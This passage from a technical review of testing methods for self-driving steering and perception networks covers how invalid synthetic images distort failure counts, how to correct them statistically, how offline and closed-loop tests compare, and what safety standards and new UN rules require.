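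Validators may do worse than these rates on a list of failures, because the invalid images that make a model fail may be harder for them to recognise.

How much the lost failures matter depends on which ones they are. If the 150 are scattered among many examples of the same few faults, the remaining 450 probably still reveal each fault. If they include every night scene, the remaining failures won't reveal a fault that appears only at night. Baresi and colleagues consider false rejections less serious because the tool can generate another image, although the test then takes longer. Generating another image helps when the rejections are random, but a validator that rejects nearly every night scene will probably reject the replacement too. DeepRoad's validator made this kind of error when it rejected every frame of real rain.

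Combining several checks can cause more valid images to be wrongly rejected. If a test image must pass three independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 10% of valid images, together they reject about 27% of valid images (1 − 0.9³).

A developer looking for faults can reduce the loss by keeping the rejected failures in a separate list and having people inspect a sample from each weather and lighting condition. A team can also check the validator with real recordings by filming the same road from the same position in dry weather and in rain. A validator that compares road shapes should accept these pairs, so any rejection is false.

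## Correcting failure counts and using them in safety arguments

A published failure count includes failures on both valid and invalid inputs. A tester can separate the two with modest inspection and some arithmetic, and the correction can reverse a comparison between two models. Estimating how often a car would crash requires more evidence, because even a genuine failure on a recorded image may be harmless on the road.

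### How invalid inputs distort a comparison

Let v be the share of tests that are valid, r(valid) the model's failure rate on those tests and r(invalid) its failure rate on the others. The tool then reports a failure rate of

v × r(valid) + (1 − v) × r(invalid)

Suppose a tool runs 10,000 tests, of which 60% are valid. Model A fails 5% of the valid tests and 40% of the invalid ones. On the same tests, Model B fails 8% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones.

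| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 6,000 valid tests | 300 | 480 |
| Failures on the 4,000 invalid tests | 1,600 | 400 |
| Reported failures | 1,900 (19%) | 880 (8.8%) |
| Genuine share of the reports | 16% | 55% |

Model B performs worse on images that a car could encounter, but it has fewer than half as many reported failures. Anyone who chose by raw counts would pick the wrong model. Subtracting the same percentage of false reports from both counts would not change their order, so a tester has to measure the share of genuine failures separately for each model.

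The denominator of the corrected failure rate should also include only valid tests. Model A had 300 genuine failures in 6,000 valid tests, a rate of 5%. Dividing by all 10,000 tests gives 3%, because it counts every invalid test as a pass.

### Estimating the genuine share from a sample

Suppose a tool reports 2,000 failures, and reviewers inspect 100 of them chosen at random and judge 60 to be genuine. The best estimate of the genuine share is 60%, but a different 100 reports would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of shares that fit such a sample:

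(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, n is the number of reports inspected, p is the share of them that are genuine, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 60 of 100 inspected reports are genuine, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so between about 1,000 and 1,380 of the 2,000 reports are genuine. Inspecting 400 reports and finding the same share genuine would narrow the interval to 55–65%.

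A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails when p is near 0 or 1. If reviewers found no false reports among 100, it would give a range of zero width, as if they had proved that no false reports exist. The Wilson interval would allow for a false share of up to 3.7%.

Both formulas assume that the inspected reports are independent, but reports from neighbouring video frames are not. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports from each stretch of road and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same stretch. If the 100 reports come from ten stretches, with ten similar frames from each, and ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 18 independent reports, and the interval widens to 38–79%. Reviewers can avoid much of this loss by choosing frames from many places.

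A random sample can also miss small groups of reports. Of 100 reports drawn at random from DeepTest's 6,339, about 65 would come from the Rambo model in fog and only about five from all the simple transformations together. It is better to sample each group separately, multiply the share of genuine failures in each sample by the group's total number of reports, and add up the results.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. A tester who knows the inspection's error rates can correct for those mistakes. Suppose a validator accepts a fraction a of valid inputs and a fraction b of invalid ones. If it accepts a fraction q of the reports, the estimated fraction that are genuine is (q − b)/(a − b). The validator that Baresi and colleagues built to compare road shapes accepted 75% of valid pairs and 13% of invalid ones. If it accepted 45% of a tool's reports, an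 estimated 52% of them would be genuine. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the two error rates, which may be worse for images that made a model fail.

### Inspecting the tests that passed

Reviewers who inspect only the reported failures can estimate how many are genuine, but they cannot calculate the failure rate on valid inputs, because that also requires the number of valid tests the model passed. In the example, 70% of model A's 8,100 passing tests are valid, compared with 16% of its failing ones. A tester who assumed that 16% of all the tests were valid would calculate 300 failures in about 1,580 valid tests, or 19%, the same as the uncorrected rate.

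Suppose reviewers inspect 100 failing tests and 100 passing ones, and find that 16 of the failing tests and 70 of the passing ones are valid. They would estimate 304 genuine failures and 5,670 valid passes, a failure rate of 5.1%. Combining the ends of the two Wilson intervals gives a range from about 3% to 9%. This range includes model B's true rate of 8%, so 200 inspections would not be enough to show that model A is better. Most of the uncertainty comes from the failing tests, so reviewers should spend any extra time on those.

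It helps to mix the failing and passing tests and hide the model's output while reviewers judge whether each image is valid. A reviewer who knows that the model failed may look harder for something wrong with the image, and one who built the tool may be tempted to accept it. Afterwards, reviewers can also check the model's outputs on the passing tests, because a wrong expected answer can also let a test pass when the steering is bad.

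### A fault, a failure rate and a safe system

People use test failures to support three different claims: that a model has a fault, that it fails at a certain rate, and that a system is safe enough to use. These claims require very different evidence.

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a fault exists. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They tested the part that finds obstacles in lidar data, the cloud of points that a laser scanner measures around the car. According to Baidu's specification, Apollo first discards every point outside the drivable area on its map, so a few stray points outside that area should never make an obstacle inside it disappear.

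Zhou and Sun ran three series of tests, each on 1,000 recorded frames, adding random points outside the drivable area. Apollo detected fewer obstacles in 27 frames with 10 added points, in 121 frames with 100 and in 335 frames with 1,000. The original frames normally contained more than 100,000 points. In one frame, adding 10 points caused Apollo to miss a pedestrian it had previously detected.

A real scanner might never record points scattered exactly this way, because some could lie behind a wall. This matters less here than for a steering model, since the specification requires Apollo to ignore points outside the area whatever their cause. Small differences between runs of the software might also change the number of obstacles, but they would not explain why failures became more common as Zhou and Sun added points.

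Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, Apollo's perception team replied "It might happen" and suggested retraining with altered data. The developers confirmed that Apollo could lose an obstacle this way, but did not confirm how often it would happen or that a car would hit something as a result. The tests left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame, and the step that combines lidar with radar. Either might have kept track of a pedestrian that the tested software missed. Liu and colleagues mention that the report came eight days before an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road, but Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their finding is not evidence about that crash.

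*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) later found a similar weakness with a different alteration. It tested five detectors, including one from Apollo, and found that removing as few as two points could noticeably reduce detection performance.

To make a claim about a failure *rate*, a tester needs tests that represent the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose a model fails on 20% of foggy frames and 1% of clear ones, and every test is valid. If half the test images are foggy, the measured rate is 10.5%. If fog makes up 2% of actual driving, the rate on the road is about 1.4%. A tester can make this adjustment only with a failure rate for each condition and an estimate of how common each condition is. The adjustment does not work for images that a guided search kept because they produced unusual behaviour, since weather records cannot show how often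 a driver would meet such images.

A claim that the system is safe enough also depends on what happens after a failure. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. It explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, rates a hazard by how likely people are to be exposed to it, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. A failure count includes none of these.

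Even driving on real roads supplies this evidence slowly. Woodlief and colleagues cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can rule out only death rates above about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death.

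To use raw failure counts as a measure of robustness, a tester would need a requirement for how the model should behave on invalid inputs. Borg and colleagues define robustness as how well a component works with invalid inputs or under stress. A model's behaviour on images that no working camera would record does matter, because a car's camera can break or get covered in mud. But steering exactly as before is a poor requirement if the road is no longer visible, because the right response may be to slow down and warn the driver. A failure that comes from a wrong expected answer would not measure robustness either.

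### Why an offline failure may be harmless

A car does not travel far during a brief steering error. Suppose a car is moving at 50 km/h and its model, which steers 20 times a second, turns the front wheels 13° too far for one frame. With a wheelbase of 2.8 m, the car travels 0.7 m during that frame and its heading changes by about 3.3°. If the model never corrected this, the car would drift sideways by about 0.8 m every second. If the model steers properly on the following frames, it will probably bring the car back before the car leaves the lane. The real effect would be smaller, because a car's wheels cannot turn by 13° in a twentieth of a second.

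A model can also steer differently from a human driver and still drive correctly. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, trained the Autumn and Chauffeur designs to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track. For each model, they took 18 scenarios from a lap in which the car stayed on the track. An offline test that compared the model's steering with a human's wrongly flagged 4 of the 18 as failures for Autumn and 5 for Chauffeur.

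Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's false alarms. In one, the human was correcting the car's path after a fast bend while the model steered almost straight. In another, the model began to steer left a few frames before the human did. The car drove safely anyway, so the large "errors" were differences in driving style.

### Why small errors can add up

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model with small offline errors will drive safely. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) connected three models from the Udacity contest, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, to a driving simulator. They generated 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A model failed the offline test if its steering differed from the simulator's reference steering by at least 2.5° on average over the scenario. It failed the closed-loop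 test, in which it steered the car itself, if it strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane.

| Result of the 90 scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Failed only the closed-loop test | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed only the offline test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. In one scenario, the model's error was below 1° on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. This can happen when a small error persists. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase stay 1° off, the car follows a gentle arc and is about 1.6 m off course after 22.5 m, which takes 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

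The offline limit of 2.5° may have been too loose. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car drives straight, 2.5° away from the right direction. But if the *front wheels* stay 2.5° off, the car curves away and is about 4 m off course in that time, and a steady error of about 0.6° is enough to move it one metre. Halving the limit did not change the team's conclusion, but 1.25° is still about twice 0.6°. An average error also ignores direction, which matters because errors on the same side accumulate on the road, while those that alternate between left and right largely cancel out.

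When a model failed the offline test, it also failed in closed loop in 74 of 76 cases. This is weak evidence that offline failures are dangerous, because the models failed 83% of all the scenarios in closed loop, so most scenarios picked at random would also have ended in a failure. Each of the 76 offline failures was also based on an average over a whole drive, whereas each of DeepTest's reports concerns the steering on a single altered frame.

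### A replication that found closer agreement

Stocco and colleagues replicated an earlier version of this study and disagreed with part of it. They argued that averaging over a whole drive hides errors, because a car may drive well for most of the route and badly only just before it leaves the road. They also pointed out that the simulator's autopilot and the model follow different paths and so receive different images. The autopilot's steering may therefore be wrong for the image the model receives.

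Their replication handled both problems. They altered the camera images during driving, for example with noise, blur or fog, and recorded 18 drives per model in which the car left the track. They calculated the offline error for only the last three seconds before each departure. They used a human's steering angle on the most similar image in the training set as the correct angle.

With this method, the offline and closed-loop verdicts in a simulator agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86% of cases, respectively. When the team instead averaged the error over whole drives, the offline test in the simulator missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

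The closer agreement depends on hindsight, since the method uses the closed-loop result to choose which three seconds to examine. A tester with only recorded images cannot do this. Every drive with altered images in the study also ended with the car leaving the track, so the study cannot show how often a large steering error on a foggy image is harmless. Readers of DeepTest's or DeepRoad's count would want to know that rate.

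The two studies are reasonably consistent. Steering errors tend to appear in the images just before a car leaves the road, but a total or average over many frames can easily hide them.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains why offline and closed-loop tests can disagree. An offline test scores a model in situations that arose from an expert's driving, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that arise from its own driving. Offline scores also often penalise reasonable alternatives to what the expert did.

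### Offline scores for newer driving systems

Many newer systems predict the path the car should take instead of a steering angle. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven such systems and found no significant correlation between closed-loop driving scores and offline error, measured as the distance between predicted and human paths. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that systems with smaller offline errors always drove better. The seven pairs of scores in their table give a weaker correlation of about −0.14.

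A different offline score matched the closed-loop ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It is based on whether the predicted path would hit something or leave the road, and on how much progress the car would make. Some systems still changed places, such as SafeDrive, a cautious system that came third offline but fifth in closed loop, where the scoring penalised slow driving. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues took the scores from several papers.

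*DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark, reports similarly mixed results. The system with the smallest offline error did not drive best, although the one with the largest error drove worst. The paper concludes that offline tests on difficult and varied scenes can still be useful.

These results suggest a better way to score altered road images. A tool could calculate where the predicted steering would take the car over the next few seconds and report a failure only if the car would leave the lane, instead of counting every deviation beyond a fixed number of degrees. This requires predictions for consecutive frames with consistent rain or fog. The worst cases would still need a closed-loop test.

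### What standards and regulations ask for

Safety standards treat test results as one part of a larger argument. ISO 26262 mainly concerns malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. A steering network can run exactly as trained and still steer badly in fog, and this kind of failure does not fit well under malfunctions. Borg and colleagues held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, who confirmed that much of the standard conflicts with how deep neural networks work. For example, the standard calls for source code review, but a network's behaviour lies in its weights.

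Three later documents deal more directly with this problem:

- ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short. It asks developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and includes the data that developers use for training and testing.
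- UL 4600, first published in 2020, asks for a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that an autonomous product is safe enough for a stated use.

A confirmed failure on a synthetic image is easy to use in this kind of work. If a model steers off the road in realistic fog, the developer has found a triggering condition and has to fix the model, restrict where the car may drive or explain why the risk is acceptable. Using a low failure count as evidence of safety is harder. The developer would have to justify the choice of images, the tolerance and the expected steering angles, and explain how the offline result relates to the behaviour of the whole car.

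International regulation has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. An official of the responsible working party, quoted by CTV News, expects them to enter into force in January 2027.

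According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the technical regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests, run a safety management system, document a safety case and monitor vehicles after release. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

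CTV News reports that manufacturers must also ensure that their testing meets strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers how to assess the credibility of simulations. A manufacturer that submitted results from synthetic road images would probably have to show in a similar way that the images were realistic enough to support its conclusions.

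Some of the details are unsettled as of December 2026. A UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left open issues including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A follow-up group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes safety cases, end-to-end driving systems and the safety of the intended functionality (the subject of ISO 21448).

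### What a paper should publish

Readers can check a failure count against a failure rate only if they know the number of tests. Liu and colleagues report about 2,000 "undesirable responses" from Chauffeur on 5,615 input scenes at their loosest tolerance. The failure rate at that tolerance was 0.4%, whereas dividing the failures by the scenes gives 36%. The count and the 0.4% rate agree if each scene was used in 89 tests, or about 500,000 tests in total, but the paper introduces 75 new metamorphic relations, not 89, and does not state the number of tests.

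As with DeepTest, the violation rate depends heavily on the tolerance. Chauffeur's average was 37.8% at the tightest tolerance, 22.0% at the default, 7.3% at a looser one and 0.4% at the loosest. Liu and colleagues write that they inspected all the images to make sure they were reasonably realistic. A reader would need their criteria and the number of images they rejected to judge that inspection.

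Merabishvili and colleagues give a more useful breakdown for their image generator. For each setting, their table lists the number of starting points, the number of images people accepted as valid, and the fault rate. They define the fault rate as the share of human-validated images that the classifier gets wrong, but the published values are the number of validated images divided by the number of starting points. In one experiment with handwritten digits, 15 validated images from 161 starting points gave a "fault rate" of 9.3%. That figure measures how productive the generator was, not how often the classifier fails on valid images. Readers can discover the discrepancy only because the table includes both counts.

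A paper that reports failures on altered road images should publish at least the following:

- The number of seed images, and the number of tests, passes and failures for each model, transformation and setting.
- The tolerance with its unit, and the failure counts at several other tolerances.
- The model's failure rate on unaltered images. If a generative network adds the weather, the paper should also give the rate on images that the network has redrawn without changing the weather.
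- The method for choosing which failing and passing tests to inspect, the exact question put to reviewers, each reviewer's verdict before any discussion, and the rule for split votes.
- The error rates of any validator, measured on failing tests as well as on ordinary ones, and the images it rejected.
- The altered images with the expected and predicted steering angles, or the code, settings and trained networks needed to reproduce them exactly.
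- The results of any closed-loop tests, including failures that turned out to be harmless.

The images matter most because another team can use them to repeat the inspection with its own reviewers and a different definition of validity. A comparison based on re-created rain, like the one by Deng and colleagues, cannot show whether the original images were realistic.

If two reviewers each spend a minute per test on 100 failing and 100 passing tests, the inspection takes less than seven person-hours. For a tool that reports thousands of failures, this sample is enough to tell whether the share of genuine failures is closer to 20% or 80%, provided that the sampled images come from many different scenes.
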